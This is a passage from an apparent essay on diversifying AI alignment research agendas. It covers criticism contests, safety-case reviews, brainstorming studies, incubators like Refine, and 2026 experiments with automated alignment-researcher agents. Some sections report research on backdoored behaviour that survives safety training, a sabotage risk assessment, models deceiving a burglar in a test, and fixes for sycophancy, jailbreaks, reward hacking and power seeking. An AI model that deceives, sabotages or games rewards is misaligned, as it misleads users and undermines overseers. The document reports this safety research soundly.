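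The replies disputed Soares's premise more than his logic. Shah agreed that his own plans didn't deal with a sharp left turn, but he thought one was unlikely and was working on the situations he did expect. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who coauthored the work on truthful AI, said it was never meant to solve the hardest part of alignment. He couldn't yet see that part clearly, and preferred to build up related knowledge and return to it from time to time.

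Other researchers said Soares had misdescribed their work. Wentworth, for example, said Soares had mistaken a subject from one conversation for Wentworth's main project. Soares had written most of the opposing views as imaginary dialogues and had not checked them with most of the people concerned, because checking had delayed publication. He admitted this, but one reader thought he should have criticised their published work instead.

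No one announced a change of agenda in these replies, but the replies did help to locate the disagreement. Shah said he cared a lot about whether the sharp left turn was likely and wanted more work on that question, because the answer would affect which plans were worth pursuing.

Soares later wrote that trying to settle old disagreements was a poor use of most people's time. He estimated, very roughly, that he had spent 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Christiano and another 105 with four people who then worked at Open Philanthropy. He had tried ordinary argument, facilitated discussion, slow correspondence and live written debate, and none seemed to resolve disagreements noticeably faster.

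This is one person's recollection, and Soares accepted that a more skilful arguer might do better. He still recommended that researchers write down what they believe, because a good argument can persuade bystanders even when it doesn't persuade its target. He also thought occasional clashes could reveal weak arguments or a promising path that someone had missed. If he is right, staged debates are more useful for people still choosing an agenda than for those who have spent ten years on one.

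### Paying for criticism

A prize can attract critics nobody would have thought to invite. In 2022 a group of effective altruists ran a competition for criticism of their movement's ideas and work. The organisers promised $100,000 in prizes in *Announcing a contest* and eventually awarded $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. The competition covered much more than AI, but one of the largest prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

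A judge who read 170 entries thought the contest had gone very well and produced dozens of new points. But most entrants made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. The judge suggested that the movement might be ignoring its critics, that critics might not be reading earlier work, or that there might be only a few obvious criticisms. Whichever is right, critics can also converge, and paying for more criticism may mostly produce repeated points.

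The organisers' choices can further narrow the criticism a contest attracts. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, but urged readers to ask what kinds of criticism the announcement implied they would not reward. Another critic thought that most of the winning essays were not really criticisms of effective altruism. Entrants who want the money have a reason to write what they think the judges will like, so a contest is probably better at finding errors that the organisers would recognise than at challenging their basic outlook.

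Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest was more directly about a funder's beliefs. Entrants wrote about how soon AI would match human abilities and how likely people would then be to lose control of it, with catastrophic results. A panel of Open Philanthropy staff chose six winners from 135 entries and divided $225,000 among them. One of the two top prizes went to an argument that financial market prices did not reflect an early arrival of transformative AI, and the other to an argument that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn.

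Both essays gave the foundation reasons to be less worried, but its spending on AI safety has since grown enormously. This doesn't prove that the staff ignored them, because AI also advanced quickly after 2023. The judges had said they did not endorse every winning argument. Neither question was about which safety agendas deserved money, so even a convincing essay might have changed the size of the budget but not how the foundation divided it.

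### Reviewing a laboratory's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Its reviewers have a narrower task than Soares did, because they examine one argument about one system. The company has also usually agreed to hear the result.

Anthropic announced an internal team in January 2024 to find ways its alignment techniques and tests could fail. The team soon helped show that standard safety training could fail to remove bad behaviour that researchers had deliberately planted in a model. This is one of the better examples of criticism leading to new research. The result reduced confidence in a common technique, and the planted behaviour gave other researchers something to study. The critics had the time and computing power to run experiments rather than only write a report.

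In 2025 Anthropic published an argument that the risk of sabotage by one of its models was very low but not completely negligible. An internal team at the company and the outside testing organisation METR reviewed the argument, broadly accepted its conclusion and criticised some of its reasoning. That year OpenAI also asked outside experts, including METR, to review its tests of whether people could retrain a model for dangerous purposes once it was openly released. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations, rejected others and released the model.

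These reviews improved tests and arguments, as intended. They provided little evidence about whether a company had chosen the right research agenda, because nobody had asked the reviewers to assess that. Agreement between a company and its reviewers is also weaker evidence if they share staff, friends or funders, as METR and the laboratories do to some extent.

Most published alignment research gets no such review. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red team that had examined its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28%.

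Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for the field, including red-team review by default, published critiques and rewards for people who find flaws. The requirements become stricter as the stakes rise:

| Kind of claim | Some of what Navaie would require |
|---|---|
| Early ideas | Clear labels on conjectures and a list of uncertainties |
| Findings used to steer research agendas | A plan for the analysis, full reporting of failures and materials for replication |
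| Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk | An independent or adversarial check and a red-team report |
| Claims used to justify releasing a system | All eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information |

This is sensible if the aim is to stop people from relying on weak safety claims. It would do less to prevent premature convergence, because a finding that no red team has examined could still redirect a whole field towards one agenda. But requiring red teams for all early work would be worse, since new ideas are easy to attack and their supporters have few resources to defend them.

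The list of duties in Navaie's code mentions devil's advocates, but the scoring guide replaces that principle with one about whether research is useful to decision makers. A paper could therefore get full marks without anyone arguing against its basic approach. Navaie includes safeguards against box-ticking, such as spot audits and a lottery to choose which claims are checked independently, but the proposal is too new for anyone to know whether they work.

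### What a red team needs

Members of a red team need enough independence to reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing their jobs, funding or friends. Even outsiders may lack this independence, because they may share a funder with the people they are reviewing or hope to work for them. Committed opponents of the agenda, on the other hand, could lose face by concluding that it is good. A funder could choose some reviewers who doubt the agenda and some who have no settled view, and publish how it chose them.

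Red teams also need access to unpublished results, failed experiments and the people who know the agenda best. Otherwise, they may attack a plan that nobody holds. *Disagreements about Alignment* suggests that outsiders start with the published plan and consult its leading researchers only after finding a flaw worth their attention. That would save the researchers time, but according to the essay, probably few people fully understand an agenda as complicated as Christiano's. A red team's first useful product might be a clear statement of what the agenda assumes.

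Finally, a red team needs the right to present its findings to whoever controls the agenda's money or staff, and to get a written reply, but it doesn't need a veto. It would help if that person said beforehand what evidence would lead them to reduce support, since it is easy to explain away a flaw after seeing it.

Even a red team with all of this may leave a field without a better agenda to pursue. *Disagreements about Alignment* gives a good example of technical criticism. Some researchers hoped that an AI system could infer people's values from their behaviour. Stuart Armstrong argued that almost any behaviour fits almost any values if one can assume anything about how irrational people are. Someone who keeps smoking may want to smoke, or may want to stop but fail. Armstrong's argument identified an assumption that the agenda needed but didn't provide a replacement.

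The value of finding a flaw in a research agenda depends on the alternative agendas. Suppose a laboratory thinks its main agenda has a 30% chance of working, and a red team shows the real chance is 5%. If the next best agenda has a 20% chance, the laboratory can switch and become four times as likely to succeed. If the next best has a 6% chance, switching gains only one percentage point. If it has a 3% chance, the laboratory should keep its original agenda despite the flaw.

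## Whether outside facilitators and newcomers produce new approaches

A laboratory that finds a serious flaw in its research agenda still needs an alternative. It can ask a facilitator to help its own researchers think of one, or bring in people who start from different ideas. Psychologists have good evidence about how small groups produce ideas in 15-minute sessions, but the evidence about new research agendas comes mostly from a few programmes that never compared their participants with similar people who didn't take part.

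### How a facilitator runs a session

Facilitators' methods vary, but a typical session goes roughly like this:

1. The facilitator states the question without suggesting an answer.
2. Members write down ideas alone for a few minutes.
3. The facilitator goes round the group collecting one idea at a time and records them all without discussion.
4. Members ask questions about the ideas and combine or extend them.
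5. They judge the ideas only at the end, often by ranking them privately.

Suppose ten safety researchers meet to discuss how to discover a model's hidden goals. In an ordinary meeting, a senior researcher might suggest interpretability tools in the first minute, and everyone else would spend the hour refining that suggestion. If they all write down their ideas first, someone's idea of searching the training data gets onto the list before anyone knows what the senior researcher thinks. Writing first protects people from fixing on a familiar first idea, as the chess players did when they missed the shorter checkmate.

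Facilitators also affect the result, because they word the question, group the answers and decide when to move on. *Facilitator influence in group support systems* (Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft, 1998) calls this a paradox, since a facilitator can't help a group without changing what it produces. The paper suggests training and standards, and says strict impartiality may be too much to expect. In AI safety, anyone who knows enough to follow the discussion probably has a view about which agendas are promising. An outsider would be less biased but might not notice that two differently worded ideas are the same.

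### Why groups that talk produce fewer ideas

The rules of brainstorming are to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and criticise nothing. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, researchers compare a real group's ideas with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working separately, counting duplicates only once.

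*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared brainstorming groups with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with two-person groups, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In the first, 48 German school pupils had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. When pupils expected the researchers to compare them individually, groups of four produced about 32 ideas, while four pupils working separately produced 84. The pupils working separately also had about 13 good ideas, compared with three for the groups. Their ideas were no more original on average, so they probably had more good ones mainly because they had more ideas.

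Pupils who expected the researchers to pool their ideas produced fewer ideas. They produced 24 in groups and 65 when working separately. Some of them may have left the work to others, but this can't explain most of the gap between groups and individuals.

The second experiment supports the advice to put off judgment. Students working alone produced about 47 ideas per topic when nobody was watching, but about 26 when they expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them. However, a third experiment gave little evidence that fear of evaluation was the main problem in groups.

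The main problem seems to be production blocking, meaning people have to wait while somebody else talks. In the fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put some students in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was speaking. Some of these students could speak only when nobody else was speaking, and others could ignore the lights.

| How the four students worked | Ideas in 15 minutes |
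|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear one another | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working individually in the usual way | 106 |

Having to take turns roughly halved the number of ideas, even when students couldn't hear what the others said. The groups in one room talked for only 73% of the session, so a shortage of time wasn't the reason. Each condition had only three groups, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the differences are large and agree with most earlier work.

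Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx propose in *Production blocking and idea generation* that waiting to express one idea interferes with thinking of the next. Diehl and Stroebe suggest letting people write their ideas down, and cite tentative support from an earlier experiment with groups of three.

Listing ideas is only a small part of research, which also involves gradually ruling ideas out with evidence. *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence* (2004) describes an experiment closer to research, in which people had to discover a rule as evidence accumulated over many trials. Four people working separately again produced more ideas than four people working face to face.

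### What a trained facilitator adds

A good facilitator can prevent much of the loss of ideas that occurs when people brainstorm in a group. Offner, Kramer and Winter (1996), in *The Effects of Facilitation, Recording, and Pauses on Group Brainstorming*, found that groups with a trained facilitator produced more ideas than groups without one, and about as many as people working separately. Oxley, Dzindolet and Paulus reported a similar result the same year for groups with highly trained facilitators.

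That is a real improvement, but the groups only matched people who had never met. *Why Groups Are Less Effective than Their Members* (Stroebe and Diehl, 1994) had reached the same conclusion about other remedies for blocking. Stroebe and Diehl thought brainstorming stays popular partly because people wrongly believe groups are good at producing ideas.

Participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that a session worked. *The Impact of Brainstorming Techniques on Subsequent Group Processes* (Kramer et al., 1997) compared untrained groups with groups that used either brainstorming or a procedure based on writing ideas separately. Groups that used either technique were happier with their work and thought their process was more effective, but their decisions were no better. Many studies have also found no evidence that groups pick out their own best ideas more often than chance.

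An AI safety team that only wants a longer list of options could ask everyone to write alone for 15 minutes instead of paying a facilitator. A facilitator is more useful if people have to meet anyway.

Specialists may benefit more from meeting than these experiments suggest. Students discussing unemployment mostly know the same things, so they have little to learn from one another. An economist and an interpretability researcher might together think of a method that neither could have invented alone, though they would probably need more than 15 minutes.

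### Sandpits and Ideas Labs

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, runs workshops called sandpits. Each brings together about 20 to 30 researchers from different disciplines, usually for five days, and EPSRC sets aside money for projects that result. Participants first define the problem, then form teams, develop ideas and revise them after hearing comments. Professional facilitators run the sessions, while a director and mentors help steer the research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) uses a similar format, the Ideas Lab, after which it invites selected teams to write full proposals.

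Sandpits delay commitment because participants don't have to arrive with a finished project or a team. They also rely heavily on small groups. If 25 people shared one hour of general discussion equally, each would speak for less than two and a half minutes, and blocking would be severe.

The week's deadline may work against the most unusual ideas. A researcher needs to find teammates by about midweek, and an idea that several strangers can grasp in an afternoon may be fairly close to what they already know. An idea that needs two years of mathematics before anyone can judge it would do badly.

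A sandpit with money set aside will nearly always produce new projects, so a funder learns little about the format by counting them. Reports of new collaborations are more informative, but researchers also form collaborations when an ordinary call for proposals requires them. A funder could learn more by dividing its budget between a sandpit and an ordinary call on the same question, then having reviewers judge how different the approaches are without knowing which format produced each project.

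### Refine

Adam Shimi's incubator, Refine, was the most direct attempt to produce new alignment agendas. Conjecture published the design in July 2022, and the programme ran from August to October. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker connected with effective altruism, funded it. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing.

Shimi was the only mentor, and participants weren't supposed to join a research agenda of his. To avoid the narrowing he saw in ordinary mentoring, he would act as a generalist who could find something useful and something wrong in almost any approach. When choosing participants, he put resourcefulness first, access to unusual ideas second and understanding of alignment third. He didn't think they needed to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning.

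The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and different ways of thinking about alignment. Participants then spent ten weeks repeating a cycle:

1. A participant came up with an idea and explored it.
2. The participant and Shimi discussed its assumptions, its useful parts and its limits.
3. If the discussion suggested a way forward, the participant pursued it. Otherwise, the participant wrote up the idea and started on another.

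Shimi worried that constant evaluation would wear people down, so he planned to judge applicants before the programme, judge the programme itself afterwards, and focus on helping participants in between. This resembles a facilitator's rule of keeping the production of ideas separate from judging them. But the separation was only partial, because each idea's faults were discussed immediately.

Refine was a limited test of newcomers because only one of its five participants was fairly new to the alignment field. Two already had close contact with the field, and two had thought a good deal about alignment on their own. Four of the five came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia.

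By the end, the participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, though neither idea was radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Conjecture reported in November 2022 that Shimi scored this as zero out of five against his original target.

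The participants were much more positive. All of them said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers thought participants had come to understand the problem deeply, although others gave negative feedback. Brainstorming groups were also pleased with procedures that didn't improve their decisions, so Shimi was right to keep participants' satisfaction separate from the target.

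Shimi gave three main reasons for missing it. The first was that Refine had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities with a strong interest in AI risk, so the applicants were similar in many ways. He said there was no way they were going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. The second was that Refine selected participants who were each weaker in at least one trait that independent research demands, such as coping with its emotional and material difficulties or learning from mistakes.

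The third problem was the programme itself. The group mostly discussed two of Shimi's own ideas about how to approach alignment, and he gave feedback. He thought he should have started with a broad tour of existing work, more explicit exercises and an early effort to find holes in people's models of alignment. A generalist mentor can evidently bring a framework too, which fits Griffith and colleagues' doubts about impartiality.

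The proposed tour of existing work may help newcomers waste less time, but studying every established approach first may also make it harder for them to think of anything different. Shimi's diagnosis doesn't establish how much a newcomer should know, since nobody ran Refine both with and without such a tour.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of producing researchers with new agendas, because it left them to work out what would solve alignment. He thought his own team at Conjecture should tackle that question directly. He considered himself worse at field-building than most people who did it, and other programmes had begun to fill the gap that had frustrated him. The main gap he expected MATS to leave was outreach to people with very different backgrounds.

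Zero radically different agendas from five people is weak evidence against the idea of an incubator. Suppose 5% of such people would start one without help, and a good programme raises this to 15%. A cohort of five would still have about a 44% chance of producing none in the good programme, compared with about 77% in a programme that had no effect.

Three months is also a short time in which to judge. In 2023 one participant, Tamsin Leake, founded Orthogonal, an organisation that tried to specify mathematically a goal that a very capable system could safely pursue. Another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, cofounded Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. Both agendas were unusual at the time. Refine may have helped, but both participants were already interested in alignment, and Timaeus also appears among the successes of MATS.

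### PIBBSS and the problem of credit

In 2022, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began pairing researchers who study natural and social systems with mentors in AI safety. Conjecture's plan for Refine describes PIBBSS's aim as diversification, but not necessarily the creation of new approaches. PIBBSS started by considering which kinds of expertise alignment researchers might find useful. This makes it easier for newcomers to contribute but could exclude people whose relevance isn't yet obvious.

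Shimi thought PIBBSS had assembled a more varied group than Refine had. It still had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. This gap matters because Gillian Hadfield had these fields in mind when she criticised the idea of a common-sense set of human values.

One promising result came through a later PIBBSS scheme for longer-term affiliates. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and colleagues used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how much information about the past is needed to predict the future. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), they trained a small network, similar to a language model, to predict a random process whose states were hidden from it. The theory implies that an ideal predictor would track the probability of each hidden state, and that these probabilities would form a particular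 fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues found that pattern in the network's internal activity.

Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers, both newcomers to AI safety, brought a theory to the field that made a precise prediction, which was confirmed in a small network. They went on to found Simplex. But most counts of the field would classify their work as interpretability, so a new approach can leave a diversity score unchanged.

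It is hard to say which programme deserves the credit. Shai did part of the work as a PIBBSS affiliate, Riechers was in MATS for some of it, and Gietelink Oldenziel, formerly of Refine, was a coauthor. If all three programmes counted the paper as a success, a funder could easily conclude that there were three new approaches.

### AE Studio's search for neglected ideas

AE Studio, the software company that surveyed alignment researchers, has its own staff work on neglected ideas. It is willing to try several that are each unlikely to succeed but could matter a lot.

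One such approach is self-other overlap. Neuroscientists have found that people use some of the same brain activity to represent themselves and others, and have linked this overlap to empathy. AE Studio's researchers trained language models to have more similar internal activity when processing statements about themselves and matching statements about someone else, hoping this would make the models less likely to deceive.

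In a 2024 test, a burglar asks the model which room contains a valuable object, and the model can answer honestly or send him to the wrong room. The training reduced deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in one small model, and from 100% to under 10% in two larger ones. These large effects gave other researchers something concrete to test, but the scenario was very simple, and the results don't show that the method would work on a system with a long-term plan that depended on deceiving people.

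AE Studio's approach avoids some of Refine's difficulties, because an employee can work on a strange idea without raising money for it. The company still has to decide which ideas are both neglected and promising. Its staff may share blind spots with the rest of the field, and an idea may have few supporters because many people have quietly considered it and found it weak.

### The Alignment Project

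UK AISI's Alignment Project tried to recruit researchers from other disciplines on a much larger scale. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch.

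The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the 60 successful projects came from eight countries. Fewer than one applicant in 13 got a grant. The average award was about £450,000. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the range as £50,000 to £1 million. Grantees could also get computing resources and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

UK AISI wanted to attract people who didn't already work on alignment, so it organised its questions by academic discipline and concentrated on areas it thought the safety community underrated. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving explained that scientists like well-posed problems, and that the important problems in alignment need to be stated clearly in the language of each field. He also wanted more models that are deliberately simple, such as the perfectly rational agents of economics,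 which leave out most of reality but let researchers prove things about one part of it.

A clear question helps an outsider start, but it also passes on the questioner's view of the problem. The institute admitted that many of its alignment questions concerned debate and other ways of supervising very capable systems because its own staff had worked on those subjects. It welcomed proposals on other topics and promised to expand the neglected parts of the list later. Its reviewers also assessed proposals for relevance and actionability, which could count against an applicant who thought the list focused on the wrong problems.

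Some of the funded projects bring in ideas from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying theories of incentives and information to AI. Among other topics, they are studying "memory design", which relies on developers' ability to make an AI system forget things, something they can't do with a person. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions current methods will reach, and Silverstein and Ganguli hope to steer training towards safer ones.

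Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. One is a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous system, and the other is a study of what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects use game theory, statistics and physics, and each receives $165,000 for a first year.

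The portfolio also includes established ideas. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for Scientist AI. That idea was already well known enough for Dung and Mai to include it among their seven alignment techniques. Funding it may be a good decision, but it doesn't add a new agenda to the field.

According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI wanted its contribution to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working on more advanced systems. OpenAI said its money would not affect which projects were chosen. It makes sense for independent researchers to do this work, since a company has little commercial reason to prepare for the failure of its own methods.

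Few results had appeared by late 2026, when the first grants were less than a year old. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It examines an alignment method applied partway through a model's training, which OpenAI had published research on in March. The paper is closer to criticism than to a new approach, though careful tests of a method that companies may use are valuable.

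The fund's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 the British government announced a second round for that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Economists or physicists who become interested in alignment through one grant may return to their own fields if there isn't another, so a single round could produce many first papers but very few lasting research programmes.

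### How to find out whether a programme worked

None of these programmes has had a comparison group, so nobody knows what the participants would have done without them. The problem is worse for programmes that choose applicants well, because resourceful people with unusual ideas are the most likely to start something anyway.

UK AISI could make a rough comparison at low cost by spending five years tracking the Alignment Project's grantees and the 41 shortlisted applicants it rejected. The most useful proposals to compare would be those that only just succeeded or only just failed, since these were probably similar in quality. Some of the rejected researchers will have found money elsewhere, which would show whether the fund made new work possible or supported work that would have been funded anyway.

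A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery. Reviewers who didn't know which applicants had taken part would later judge whether each applicant's work differed from existing agendas and whether anyone else had found it useful. Without the second question, a programme could score well by producing strange ideas that nobody else finds useful.

The main obstacle to such a test is the number of participants it would need. If a programme raises the share who start a new agenda from 5% to 15%, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Refine would have had to run 28 cohorts to provide 140 participants. Several fellowships could reach that number sooner by using the same measures and pooling their results.

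## What teams of AI researchers show about assigned diversity

AI agents now do some alignment research, and their developers can run the same team many times under different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun a human research field with different mentors. Two studies from 2026 tested whether starting the agents off in different directions helps. One found a large benefit and the other found none.

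### Nine agents, with and without directions

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine automated alignment researchers (AARs) work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model, the weak teacher, labels examples for a larger one. The weak teacher made many mistakes. It stood in for people who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

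The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR). If *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *c* is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *m* is its accuracy with the new method, then

PGR = (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and training on correct labels would bring the larger model to 80%. A method that reaches 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75. The agents' task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for it, and their best PGR was 0.23.

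Each AAR was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. It came up with its own ideas, ran experiments and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. The AARs also posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code, much like the fully connected communities in Zollman's model.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent on one team received a different, deliberately vague starting point. For example, one agent was to use some interpretability tools, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. The other team received no directions.

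Claude then sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, and the researchers tracked the Shannon entropy of the team's spread across them, which would peak at about 3.2 bits if all nine agents worked in different families. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed team stayed spread out, improved faster and reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days. The undirected team reached almost three times the human result, or a little under 0.69.

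The difference is large, but it comes from only one team of each kind. The agents in a team read one another's posts, so a lucky discovery by one could improve the results of all nine. The nine results are therefore closer to one observation than to nine independent ones.

The directions also had to be vague. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these. The ideas again clustered around self-training, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the clustering but didn't remove it. These informal observations suggest that debate between copies of a model may not produce a varied list of research ideas.

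Several quite different methods did well, including some that the human researchers would have missed if they had discarded the directions they expected to fail. One method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the larger model already grouped them, and reached 0.75.

The methods are less clearly useful elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be noise.

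Anthropic describes this test as using the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives that method a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. Wen and colleagues also tried only one simple way of getting the larger model to state its preferences. The failed transfer is a good reason not to assume that high scores on small models will carry over to larger ones, but it isn't a fair test of everything the directed team found.

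### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used teams of five AARs running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to fix one of ten known faults in a small model, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Before the teams started, four other agents surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.

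Each team worked for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes to train the model. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each of three to five benchmarks. For example, a method that achieved 40% on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, and a method that achieved 0% on any benchmark would score zero. The winning methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

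The agents mostly converged on a single kind of method for each fault. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from an earlier paper. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. But agents working on jailbreaks and on concealed uncertainty switched to another method when it started to do better.

Chen and colleagues found that the breadth of a team's ideas did not track its performance. Diversity stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while scores rose. The teams working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end, and their best scores were 57%, 40% and 96%, so they did not do consistently better or worse than the rest. But some faults are harder to fix than others, so this comparison doesn't show how the same team would have done with more or less variety.

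The experiments with human-written directions are more informative. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each. They ran 30 teams that each started from one of these ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

One possible reason is that the human ideas weren't very different from what the agents would have tried anyway. For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method both trained the model to give the same honest answer whether or not it was under pressure. AI judges scored the novelty of the human ideas at 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and the agents' winning methods at 39 and 42.

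Chen and colleagues also tested whether a team benefits when its members start from different human ideas. They used jailbreaks, with seven runs of each kind of team:

| Starting point | Diversity at first | Diversity in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Five different human ideas, one per agent | 1.9 bits | About 0.4 bits |
| One human idea shared by all five agents | 1.5 bits | About 0.4 bits |
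| No human idea | Not reported | About 0.4 bits |

The 1.9 bits correspond to an effective number of about 3.7 approaches, and the 1.5 bits to about 2.8. The teams with five ideas lost their advantage within about 20 proposals, or four per agent. By the second half of a run, every kind of team had an effective number of only about 1.3. The teams with no human idea finished with the highest average score, though the difference could be due to chance.

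A rule against unoriginal proposals worked better. For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues ran the search again and let agents train a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. The rule improved the benchmark score for sycophancy and left it about the same for power seeking.

The results were more mixed when another AI model invented new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour. The novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely improved on the untrained model. A funder could similarly require originality, but would still have to find out which original ideas work.

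### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Learning from a weak teacher | Fixing a known fault |
| Starting material | Baseline methods and helper code | A shared survey of the literature |
| Directions | Vague | A complete written method |
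| Teams compared | One of each kind | Seven of each kind, for five different ideas |

Differences in how specific the directions were could explain much of the conflict. An agent told to use interpretability tools can spend days trying different ways to use them. Chen and colleagues gave agents a finished method, told them to implement it faithfully and then let them switch to something better. The agents could soon see on the leaderboard which method was ahead. Wen and colleagues had already found that specific ideas worked worse than vague directions, although Claude had written those ideas.

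Starting from different human ideas also didn't keep the agents different for long. Chen and colleagues therefore have good evidence that five different starting ideas don't help under their conditions, but they didn't test what happens when agents stay different. The directed team in April stayed different and did better.

The shared survey may have pulled the agents towards the same popular methods, but that doesn't mean a team should do without one. With internet access removed, a team working on sycophancy scored 29.4% with a survey and 20.7% without. In a related test, the score was 23.3% with the shared forum and 17.1% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than these gaps, but the results don't suggest that agents should share less.

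The newer model might also find a good direction with less help, or the directed team in April might have been lucky. Chen and colleagues' null result rests on more runs, so it deserves more weight as evidence about their own task.

The structure of the problem may also matter. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, with the same underlying model and three runs per task. The simplest agent, which kept a change only if it improved the score, did almost as well as the best agent, which explored a branching tree of options. The diversity of an agent's solutions was not associated with its final performance.

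The simple agent did best where many small changes helped, while broader searches did better where improvements were rare. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that searched narrowly until it got stuck, then broadened its search, and it outperformed all six. An earlier version of the paper, *FML-bench* (2025), found that among agents using the same language model, those with more diverse searches tended to do better. The later version also gave every agent the same code editor, so it is probably the better guide to the effect of search strategy.

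Improvements may have been easier to find in Chen and colleagues' tasks, where teams made about 80% of their eventual progress in the first quarter of a run. On the weak-to-strong problem, most earlier methods had stalled at a PGR of around 0.2. This would explain why variety helped in one case and not the other, but nobody has measured how common improvements were in either.

Chen and colleagues' result about human ideas has a precedent. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) tested whether a research agent running on GPT-4o did better when given ideas from leading papers and competition entries, or ideas written by another AI system. Neither source consistently improved its results. An agent can't benefit from a good idea it can't implement, so this may reflect the older model's limits more than the value of outside ideas.

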